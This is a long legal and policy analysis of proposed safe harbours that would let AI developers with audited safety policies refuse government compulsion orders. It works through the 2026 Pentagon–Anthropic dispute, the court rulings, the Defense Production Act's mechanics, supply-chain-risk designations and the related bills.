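# Safe harbours that would protect AI developers with audited safety policies from government compulsion orders

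## The dispute behind the idea, and the terms needed to follow it

A compulsion safe harbour is a proposed legal protection for AI developers. It would let a developer whose written safety policy had passed an independent audit lawfully refuse a government order to supply its model without the restrictions the developer places on it.

The proposal takes a position on whether a developer may ever refuse a government and whether that should depend on the developer's safety record. One possible view is that any company may decline to build what a government wants, however careless the company is. Another is that the elected government has the last word on defence, regardless of any audit. The safe harbour falls between these views because it makes refusal lawful only for developers with audited safety policies.

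This was fairly abstract until February 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to drop two restrictions on military use.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time Anthropic's restrictions caused no trouble. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the government permitted some uses that its ordinary terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but never mass surveillance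 of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary Emil Michael kept exchanging draft language by email, in a tone Lin reads as polite. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

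Two episodes soured the talks, and the parties describe both differently. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic put media reports in the record that identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

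Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would issue a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that bars or limits a supplier's products in federal procurement on security grounds. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute for directing private industry to defence needs, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Only this second threat, which Hegseth never carried out, would have led to a compulsion order, a legally binding government demand that a company supply, alter or operate its product in a stated way.

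Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then made the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. The news site The Information later published what it said was Amodei's internal memo of that day, in which he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

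Hegseth then signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

In their posts of 27 February, Trump and Hegseth also demanded that Anthropic keep working. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth announced that it would keep providing its services for up to six months. This was the closest the dispute came to actual compulsion. The demand was never tested, because Amodei had already promised to keep the models available for as long as the Pentagon needed them, with the two restrictions in place.

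### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

Hegseth's argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. In a post reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the Pentagon "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and in his view a contract that adds further limits hands the decision to "unelected tech executives". Michael added a security argument in a memo of 2 March, writing that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and that this party might alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The America First Policy Institute was the only group to file a brief for the government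 in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* attributes the operational risk to a vendor's ability to withhold critical technology or set conditions on it, whatever the vendor intends.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, granted that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on the technical ground that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was political. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life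 "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that some of this is legal only because the law has not caught up. He called the two threats against Anthropic "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He wrote that the Pentagon could choose another contractor, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

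Both sides accept that the Pentagon may take its business elsewhere. They disagree over whether a company that does sell to the military may set limits stricter than the law. Amodei's two objections also differ in whether an audit could test them. An outside tester could in principle measure how reliably Claude picks targets, but no test can settle whether bulk analysis of purchased data is compatible with democracy. Anyone designing an audit-based scheme would have to decide whether it also protects refusals based on the second objection.

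### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law from 2010. The case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation as it stood before 27 February but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The administration then removed the labels, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk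 of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of military procurement during an active conflict.

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that this means covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The evidence of any sabotage risk was thin. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it runs on Pentagon systems. The government first warned that the company might switch Claude off mid-operation, but later relied on the risk of a "poisoned" update. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing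 with the company. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. FASCSA addresses the risk that someone manipulates a product's design or operation to disrupt or otherwise affect its function. Anthropic argued that Congress had sabotage and malicious code in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas answered for the majority that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this counts as manipulation under the statute. RedState reports that he called it a "certainty" rather than a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On free speech, the majority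 held that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its public statements, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

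The two rulings are compatible because the majority found that "adversary" in the older statute implies malice, while FASCSA, whose wording is "any person", does not require it. Anthropic has won under the older statute but remains shut out under FASCSA. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the FASCSA order as an active compliance requirement. Agencies outside the Pentagon may still use Claude.

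Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing, if necessary by all its judges. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request a week later. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a designation. The government filed its opposition on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not ruled, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels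 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court has said whether a developer may disobey a compulsion order, because nobody issued one. Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government, which is narrower than a right to refuse it. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted Anthropic's good faith and ruled against it anyway. An audit certificate is, at best, evidence of care and good faith, so it would probably have changed nothing under FASCSA as that court reads it. For a certificate to protect a developer, Congress would have to write that protection into law.

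### Policies, safeguards and safe harbours

The two courts were also looking at different parts of the product, and the difference between those parts runs through the whole subject.

A usage policy is a developer's set of contractual rules on what customers may do with its model, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the policy for Pentagon work as a purely contractual limit, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

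A trained-in safeguard is a limit on behaviour that comes from training the model, such as a learned tendency to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. It stays in place whatever the contract says. Katsas's majority relied on restrictions of this sort, the ones Anthropic "encodes" into Claude. (Commercial Claude also has separate software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The government version keeps only a monitor that cannot intervene and whose scores Anthropic cannot see.)

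A developer can lift a usage policy for a government by signing a new contract. Removing a safeguard trained into a model takes engineering, since Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. An order to remove a trained-in safeguard therefore demands more than an order to sell on different terms, because the developer has to build something.

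A safety policy is broader than either. It sets out the developer's written commitments on testing, safeguards, security and the uses it will not support. For example, it could include a promise to test whether each new model can help build biological weapons, and to withhold any that can. Under the proposal, an auditor would examine this policy.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from a stated legal consequence if it meets conditions set in advance. Under US tax law, for example, most taxpayers owe no penalty for paying too little during the year if their instalments add up to at least the previous year's whole tax bill.

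The protection a safe harbour gives matters as much as the conditions for getting it. A liability safe harbour protects against lawsuits or penalties. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer, this protection might defeat or limit the claim, provided the developer had met audited standards. It would not have helped Anthropic on 24 February, when Hegseth was threatening to make the company obey and nobody was suing it over harm. A compulsion safe harbour would cover that threat without affecting the hospital's claim. It would take power from the government, which would have to enact it, rather than weaken the claims of injured people.

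A safe harbour that protected developers only from compulsion orders would still leave a government free to punish a refusal in other ways. Anthropic estimated that the measures announced against it, none of which was a compulsion order, could together cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

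## The government powers a safe harbour would have to block

A safe harbour would have to start with the Defense Production Act, because it was Hegseth's only route to a compulsion order. But a government can also put pressure on a developer without issuing an order, by blacklisting it, insisting on contract terms it will not sign, or buying from someone else. Officials also have powers to stop a model from reaching people, which a carelessly drafted safe harbour might block by accident.

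The existing powers differ in who holds them, what they can require and what refusal costs:

| Power | Who uses it | What it can require | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rating | Commerce, the Pentagon and some other agencies; contractors pass ratings on | Accepting an order and filling it first | Criminal penalties |
| Allocation order | The president, through Commerce | Supplying goods or services on stated conditions | Criminal penalties |
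| Supply-chain-risk designation | The Pentagon; other agency heads under FASCSA | Nothing | Exclusion from federal contracts |
| Contract terms | The agency that is buying | Agreement, as a condition of the sale | Loss of the contract |
| Choice not to buy | Any agency | Nothing | Loss of the sale |
| Export controls | Mainly Commerce | Keeping a product from certain recipients | Fines and prison |

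### Priority ratings and allocation orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act began with seven sets of powers, and Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The remaining powers mostly let the government direct or pay companies to produce things. They give it no obvious way to seize a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

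Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the power to compel. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, divides this power into two distinct parts. One is the priority rating, which puts the government's order ahead of other customers' orders. Applied to Claude, a rating would give the Pentagon the same product other customers get, but sooner. Agencies regularly use ratings, including for software and IT services, and nobody in the Anthropic dispute questioned them.

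A rated order is a contract or order that the Act requires a supplier to accept and to perform ahead of others. The Commerce Department's rules in *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations set two priority levels, with DX orders ahead of DO orders and both ahead of unrated orders. Each rated order needs a rating, a signature, a notice that the supplier must follow the rules, and a specific delivery date rather than "immediately". The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, and must give written reasons for a rejection. Some emergency orders allow as little as six hours. No developer could commission an audit in that time, so a safe harbour would help only developers that already held its certificate.

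The allocation power goes much further. Title I lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence needs. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that it has barely been used otherwise since the 1950s. There are therefore few past uses to show how far the power extends.

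The president has delegated both powers over industrial resources to the Commerce Department. Commerce lets some other agencies, including the Pentagon, put priority ratings on orders for approved programmes. Hegseth's officials could therefore have sent Anthropic a rated order themselves, but he would have needed Commerce or the president to issue an allocation order.

Priority ratings also pass down the supply chain, because a company that receives a rated order must use rated orders to get what it needs from its own suppliers. If a defence contractor were building a system around Claude under a rated contract, it would have to place a rated order with Anthropic, and the compulsion order would then come from a private firm. A safe harbour that covered only demands made by government officials would not cover that order.

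### Supplying Claude without the contractual limits

What the Act allows depends on what the government demands, and Rozenshtein considers two possibilities. The Pentagon might have wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards.

Both demands raise the question of whether the Act can force a company to supply something it does not make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had meant to go that far, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Recent Supreme Court cases support him. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are sceptical when an agency claims vast powers based on vague wording, and the Court used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency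 tariffs. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress plainly meant this Act to authorise some compulsion. He thinks the government's case gets weaker the less a demand resembles priority access to a product already on sale.

So each side has a reason to argue over what the product is. For the first demand, the government would probably argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product, since its weights and capabilities would not change, and that the contract is a separate matter. It could then rely on a priority rating, or on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Anthropic would probably answer that the limits are part of the service and that it offers no one a version without them. If so, the Pentagon is asking for a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover.

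Charlie Bullock, a researcher who had earlier analysed how the Act applies to AI, said that neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government. Judge Lin later found, in the procurement case, that the limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. That probably helps the government a little more, because it is hard to present a restriction as part of a product that works exactly the same way without it.

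Anthropic would also struggle to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. President Biden had already used it to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, in an executive order since rescinded. Republicans called this use of the Act "overreach". But Biden relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information, and requiring a company to report to the government is very different from requiring it to supply the government.

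### Retraining the model

An order to retrain Claude looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government does have one textual argument, that retraining might count as "services" because the Act defines the term to include the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept it, especially given the major questions doctrine.

He compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The comparison makes Anthropic's position look somewhat stronger than it is, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a statute that fills procedural gaps, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel.

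Forced retraining also raises a free-speech question that changes to usage terms barely raise. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, an order to remove safeguards would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Nobody knows whether it covers a model's refusal to help choose targets.

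The D.C. Circuit's reliance on Claude's trained-in refusals may unexpectedly help a developer resist a compulsion order. If the refusals are a designed feature, Claude without them is a different product, and the government's authority under the Act is most doubtful when it demands a product the developer does not already make.

Existing law probably protects trained-in safeguards more than usage policies, so a developer needs the safe harbour most for its usage policy. But trained-in safeguards are easier to test. If an audit-based scheme covered only what an auditor can measure, it would mainly add protection for trained-in safeguards, where the developer's legal position is already fairly strong.

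### When a supplier may already reject an order

The Commerce rules require suppliers to accept every rated order, with some exceptions. A supplier must reject an order it cannot fill by the delivery date, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. Provided it does not discriminate among customers, it may also reject an order on five other grounds, three of which matter for AI.

The most promising ground for a developer is that the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". Rozenshtein cites this ground but leaves open whether a usage policy qualifies. There is a decent case that it does, since software companies routinely sell access under licences that restrict use, and Anthropic's customers agree to its usage policy. The Pentagon accepted the two disputed limits in July 2025 but was openly unwilling to accept them the following February. The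 ban on discrimination does not obviously hurt Anthropic either. The rules forbid a supplier to impose "different terms and conditions than for comparable unrated orders", so a supplier cannot give the government worse terms than similar buyers but does not have to give it better ones.

The case against is that "terms of sale", read alongside "payment", most naturally suggests price, credit, delivery and warranty. A rule about what the buyer may do with the product afterwards fits less well. Anthropic had also allowed government customers some uses that it forbids to others, and in the autumn talks it gave up most of its remaining restrictions, so a court might doubt that its terms were regularly established. The two limits that Anthropic never gave up have a stronger claim than the rest of the policy, and on balance they seem to qualify.

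Under the Commerce Department's rule, a supplier may also reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". This is the regulatory version of the argument about new products. The Transportation Department's parallel rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, instead covers a service that the supplier is not capable of performing. Anthropic is presumably capable of retraining Claude to drop a safeguard, which might defeat its objection under the Transportation rule, but it can still reply under the Commerce rule that it performs no such service.

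The remaining ground for refusing a rated order covers items that a company makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for them in the past two years. A developer could use this ground to withhold an internal test version of its model that has no safeguards. If it has sold any of these items in those two years, however, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. Supplying the model to even one trusted agency could therefore weaken the developer's position against later orders.

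All of these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If the department directs a supplier to accept an order, the regulation gives the supplier no other ground for refusing, and it has to argue that the statute does not authorise the order. A safe harbour that only added an audited safety policy to the list of grounds would have the same weakness. To be effective, a safe harbour would have to be in the statute and remove the department's power to override it.

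The Transportation rule is a better template because it forbids a company to accept a rated order if federal law prohibits the company from meeting the order's terms. Commerce's list has only a narrower version of this ban, covering orders that would violate Commerce's own actions under the Defense Production Act and related statutes. If Congress made it unlawful for a developer to supply a model in breach of the developer's audited safety policy, a rule like Transportation's would require the developer to refuse such an order, not just allow it to. Few developers would welcome losing the freedom to make exceptions, but officials would find it much harder to talk them into complying.

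One existing restriction on orders resembles a safety policy. Nobody may use a rated order to obtain items related to developing chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president or the secretary of defence has authorised the work. Because the secretary can give that authorisation himself, the restriction does not protect a developer from him.

Allocation orders leave suppliers even less room to refuse, because eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* lists no optional grounds for refusal. A supplier that cannot comply in full must explain why and comply as far as it can. The same rule forbids a supplier to impose terms that differ from those it had before the order. Read literally, this lets a developer keep its existing usage policy. The government would answer that the statute, which outranks the regulation, lets the president set the conditions.

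### Penalties for refusal and immunity for compliance

Under section 103 of the Act, wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with a $200 million contract, so the possibility of prison for its executives would be the stronger deterrent.

Rozenshtein therefore expects a developer that received a formal order to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can happen within days. Under a safe harbour, a developer with a valid certificate could instead refuse first, and the government would have to persuade a court that the protection did not apply. If the government wanted to use a model in an operation the following week, this difference could decide whether it was able to. Defence officials would have more reason to oppose this feature than any other.

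Section 707 of the Act gives companies a further reason to obey. As the law firm Haynes Boone quotes it, "no person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for acts resulting from compliance with an order under the Act. The immunity holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. It ordinarily protects a manufacturer from claims by civilian customers whose deliveries are late because a military order went first. More troublingly, if the government ordered an AI developer to remove a safeguard and the altered model then helped someone cause a disaster, the developer could plead section 707 against the victims.

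The Act already contains a liability safe harbour for companies that do what the government orders. A developer gets immunity if it removes its safeguards under an order, but risks prosecution if it keeps them. A compulsion safe harbour would remove the risk of prosecution, but developers would still be rewarded with immunity for complying.

### A renewal to 11 December 2026

Congress renewed the Act before its 30 September expiry, but only for about ten weeks, and changed nothing except the date. Section 2004 of a government funding bill replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026", according to the Congressional Record (2026). The bill passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

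The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a longer renewal pending in the House, H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could then use Title I only for a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or for a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

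This might have slowed Hegseth down in February, because he would have needed a declared emergency, and a contract dispute is not one. But the president declares national emergencies himself, so the condition restrains a cabinet secretary more than a president who agrees with him. A draft of the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit government control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with one possible extension of 180 days. An order to supply one model to one department would probably not count as such control. None of the Title I changes that the Congressional Research Service describes settles whether the government can demand a product that a company does not sell, or whether a usage policy is a term of sale. Representative Sam Liccardo tried to add protection for AI developers but failed.

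The House Rules Committee (2026) received the same Title I language in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. That route also looks doubtful now, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. The repeated short renewals give supporters of a safe harbour an opportunity, because Congress could attach new conditions each time it renews the Act.

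Congress might also let the Act lapse, as it did in October and November 2025, but that would not free developers from orders they had already received. Haynes Boone explains that under section 717, a lapse does not affect the carrying out of contracts and obligations that companies entered into under the Act beforehand. The immunity in section 707 does not expire either.

A safe harbour that protected developers only from orders "under the Defense Production Act" would also leave the government some power to issue new orders. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department has authority over priorities under the Selective Service Act and related statutes as well as under the Defense Production Act. The Selective Service Act, better known for the military draft, lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials for the armed forces and take over the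 plant of a company that refuses. A hosted AI service may be neither an article nor a material, but the government would still have reason to try using the Act.

### Supply-chain-risk designations

The threat that Hegseth did carry out does not require a compulsion order. Section 3252, the older of the two statutes he used, lets the secretary of defence and the heads of the military departments exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, and direct contractors to exclude it as a subcontractor. FASCSA gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over their own purchases of information technology. A developer that keeps its policy commits no offence, but it loses federal business and may lose the business of contractors who depend on the Pentagon.

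A safe harbour written for the Defense Production Act would therefore not stop a designation. A developer could use it to lawfully refuse a rated order, and the Pentagon could respond by designating the developer. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the refusal itself might be grounds for the designation if it was based on safeguards the developer had trained into the model.

Congress could close this gap by changing what counts as a supply-chain risk. It could provide, for example, that a restriction is not manipulation or sabotage under either statute if the developer has disclosed it to the buyer and it forms part of an audited safety policy. Disclosure would matter more than the audit, because Judge Lin and Judge Henderson, the dissenter in Washington, both distinguished a supplier that is open about its limits from one that hides something, and neither asked for an independent audit.

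This could hurt developers who would never apply for a certificate. If Congress exempted only audited restrictions, a court could infer that Congress meant unaudited ones to count as a supply-chain risk, however openly the supplier disclosed them. A small company that had won under Lin's reading of section 3252 might then lose. The drafters could avoid this by exempting every disclosed restriction from the supply-chain statutes and requiring an audit only for protection against orders. They would also have to accept that an agency may still worry about real sabotage, because a certificate for a safety policy doesn't show whether someone has tampered with a later update.

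### Contract terms and the choice not to buy

Most of the pressure on AI developers comes through ordinary purchasing. Hegseth's January instruction gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In June a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, also addressed AI contract terms. Such instructions bind the officials who do the buying. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sign, and the only penalty is not getting the contract.

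A safe harbour against compulsion orders would not stop agencies from making unrestricted use a condition of sale, because a developer can decline the sale. To block this, Congress would have to forbid agencies from insisting on unrestricted use when they deal with an audited developer. That rule would govern how the government spends its own money. It would need a different justification, because a developer's right not to build something does not obviously include a right to be paid for building something else.

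A developer's contracts can, however, weaken its grounds for refusing a compulsion order. A developer that signs an "any lawful use" contract with one agency has shown that it supplies its model on those terms. If a second agency then sends it a rated order, the developer can no longer easily claim that its usage policy is a regularly established term of sale, or that it does not supply an unrestricted model. Rozenshtein notes that by late February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. These companies may have given up some of their grounds for refusing later orders. A safe harbour would have to specify whether a developer can regain protection after selling its model without the limits it now wants to keep.

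The government's simplest response is to decline to buy from a developer, and no serious version of the proposal would prevent that. A safe harbour would make it lawful to refuse an order, but the developer could still lose government business, and one that depended heavily on that revenue might give way without ever receiving an order. Baker similarly argues that the Defense Production Act sometimes gives the government enough leverage to get a result without using it.

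### Orders that restrict a model

The powers described so far let a government demand more from a developer than the developer is willing to give. A government may also want a model to reach fewer people. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, usually by requiring a licence. The Commerce Department runs them for most commercial products, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than under the Defense Production Act. In 2026 Anthropic faced an export-control action over its model Fable 5, and members of Congress have proposed related restrictions in the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

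The argument for a compulsion safe harbour is that an official should not be able to force a careful developer to make its product more dangerous. That argument does not apply to these orders to withhold or switch off a model, which may be mistaken or very costly but do not require the developer to make anything more dangerous. An audit is also weak evidence against such an order, because the auditor assesses a safety policy on a certain date, and the government may be responding to something nobody knew then, such as a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards. A safe harbour that let a certified developer keep the model running in that situation would work against its own purpose.

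Loose drafting could still let developers refuse orders to disable a model. A statute that allowed audited developers to refuse any order to "alter or operate" a model in a stated way would, on its face, have this effect. To avoid it, the protection would have to exclude orders to restrict, suspend or secure a model. It could still cover orders to supply a model or loosen its safeguards.

Some orders would both compel and restrict. An allocation order that reserved a developer's computing capacity for the Pentagon would compel supply to one customer by cutting off others. Officials could also use a restriction to compel a developer, for instance by holding up an export licence until it dropped a limit on military use. Because the licence decision would look like a restriction, a safe harbour could cover it only if a court were allowed to examine why the government had acted, and judges are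 usually reluctant to do that where national security is involved.

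## Proposals so far: protection without audits, and audits in exchange for other protection

No bill in Congress or California appears to offer developers immunity from compulsion orders in exchange for an audit. Some lawmakers and researchers have proposed protecting developers from government pressure without requiring an audit. Others have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits or state laws if they accept audits or publish information about their models.

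| Proposal | Protects the developer from | What the developer must do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liccardo's amendment | Retaliation by federal agencies | Limit risky uses of its product | Lost in committee, March 2026 |
| Ball's certification scheme | Lawsuits over customers' misuse | Meet a private body's standard | Policy paper, 2025 |
| California's SB 813, first version | Injury and property lawsuits | Get its model certified | Replaced by later versions |
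| California's SB 813, as signed | Very little | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | Signed September 2026 |
| RISE Act | Lawsuits over professionals' use of AI | Publish technical documents | Introduced June 2025 |
| OpenAI's request | State AI laws | Cooperate with the federal government | Sent to the White House, March 2025 |
| Great American AI Act draft | State laws on building models | Hire a licensed verifier, if large | Split into smaller bills |
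| FRONTIER Act | State frontier-safety laws | Hire a licensed verifier, if very large | Under revision, November 2026 |

### Liccardo's amendment

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, announced an amendment to the Defense Production Act on 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth's post designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026), the amendment would stop agencies "retaliating against vendors and developers of high-risk technologies" that limit how their products are deployed in order to reduce the risk to US citizens. Liccardo said agencies must not punish such companies with either of the measures Hegseth had threatened, the supply-chain label or an order under the Act. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI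 fight* (2026) reported that Democrats in both chambers were preparing responses to the dispute.

The amendment required nothing of a developer except the restriction itself. As Liccardo described it, nobody would check whether the restriction made anyone safer or whether the company was careful in other ways. A developer with poor security and one popular restriction would have had the same protection as a developer with a thorough safety policy.

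The amendment might also have done less about compulsion than he hoped, because whether an order counts as retaliation depends on the motive behind it. When Hegseth threatened an order in February, he wanted Claude without its restrictions, and he could have argued that the order was a way to get the model, not a punishment. The amendment would have worked better against the designation, which gave the Pentagon no access to anything and which officials announced in angry public posts. It would have been harder to enforce against officials who kept their reasons private.

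The reference to US citizens narrows the protection further. The protection easily covers a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. But the people most at risk from an unreliable autonomous weapon are often foreigners, so a developer that refused to support one would have to point to the danger to American troops or American bystanders.

Liccardo made his case to the House Financial Services Committee on 4 March. He accepted that the Pentagon could ignore Anthropic's warnings or buy from another company, and objected only to it punishing Anthropic for the warnings. He compared Anthropic to the builder of a jet fighter telling the pilot when to brake (transcript in Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture*, 2026). He also warned that companies afraid of the government would stop speaking honestly about what their products can do. This seems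 to be his best argument for not requiring an audit, since the government needs to hear about dangers from careless developers too.

The committee voted 25 to 16 against the amendment, along party lines. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports two Republican objections. Warren Davidson called the amendment "out of place" in a normally bipartisan statute and said Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI. French Hill, the committee's chair, said the Act should be about managing scarcity and that members should worry about "undercutting all government authority".

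Hill's point about scarcity arguably helps Liccardo. There was no shortage of Claude, and Anthropic was offering to keep supplying it. An order to remove the contractual limits would have used a statute meant for shortages to win a dispute over contract terms. Hill was more persuasive when he said that defence procurement will always involve uses somebody dislikes, and that this doesn't make the government retaliatory. A ban on retaliation would leave judges to decide when hard bargaining had become punishment, even though the same threat can be both.

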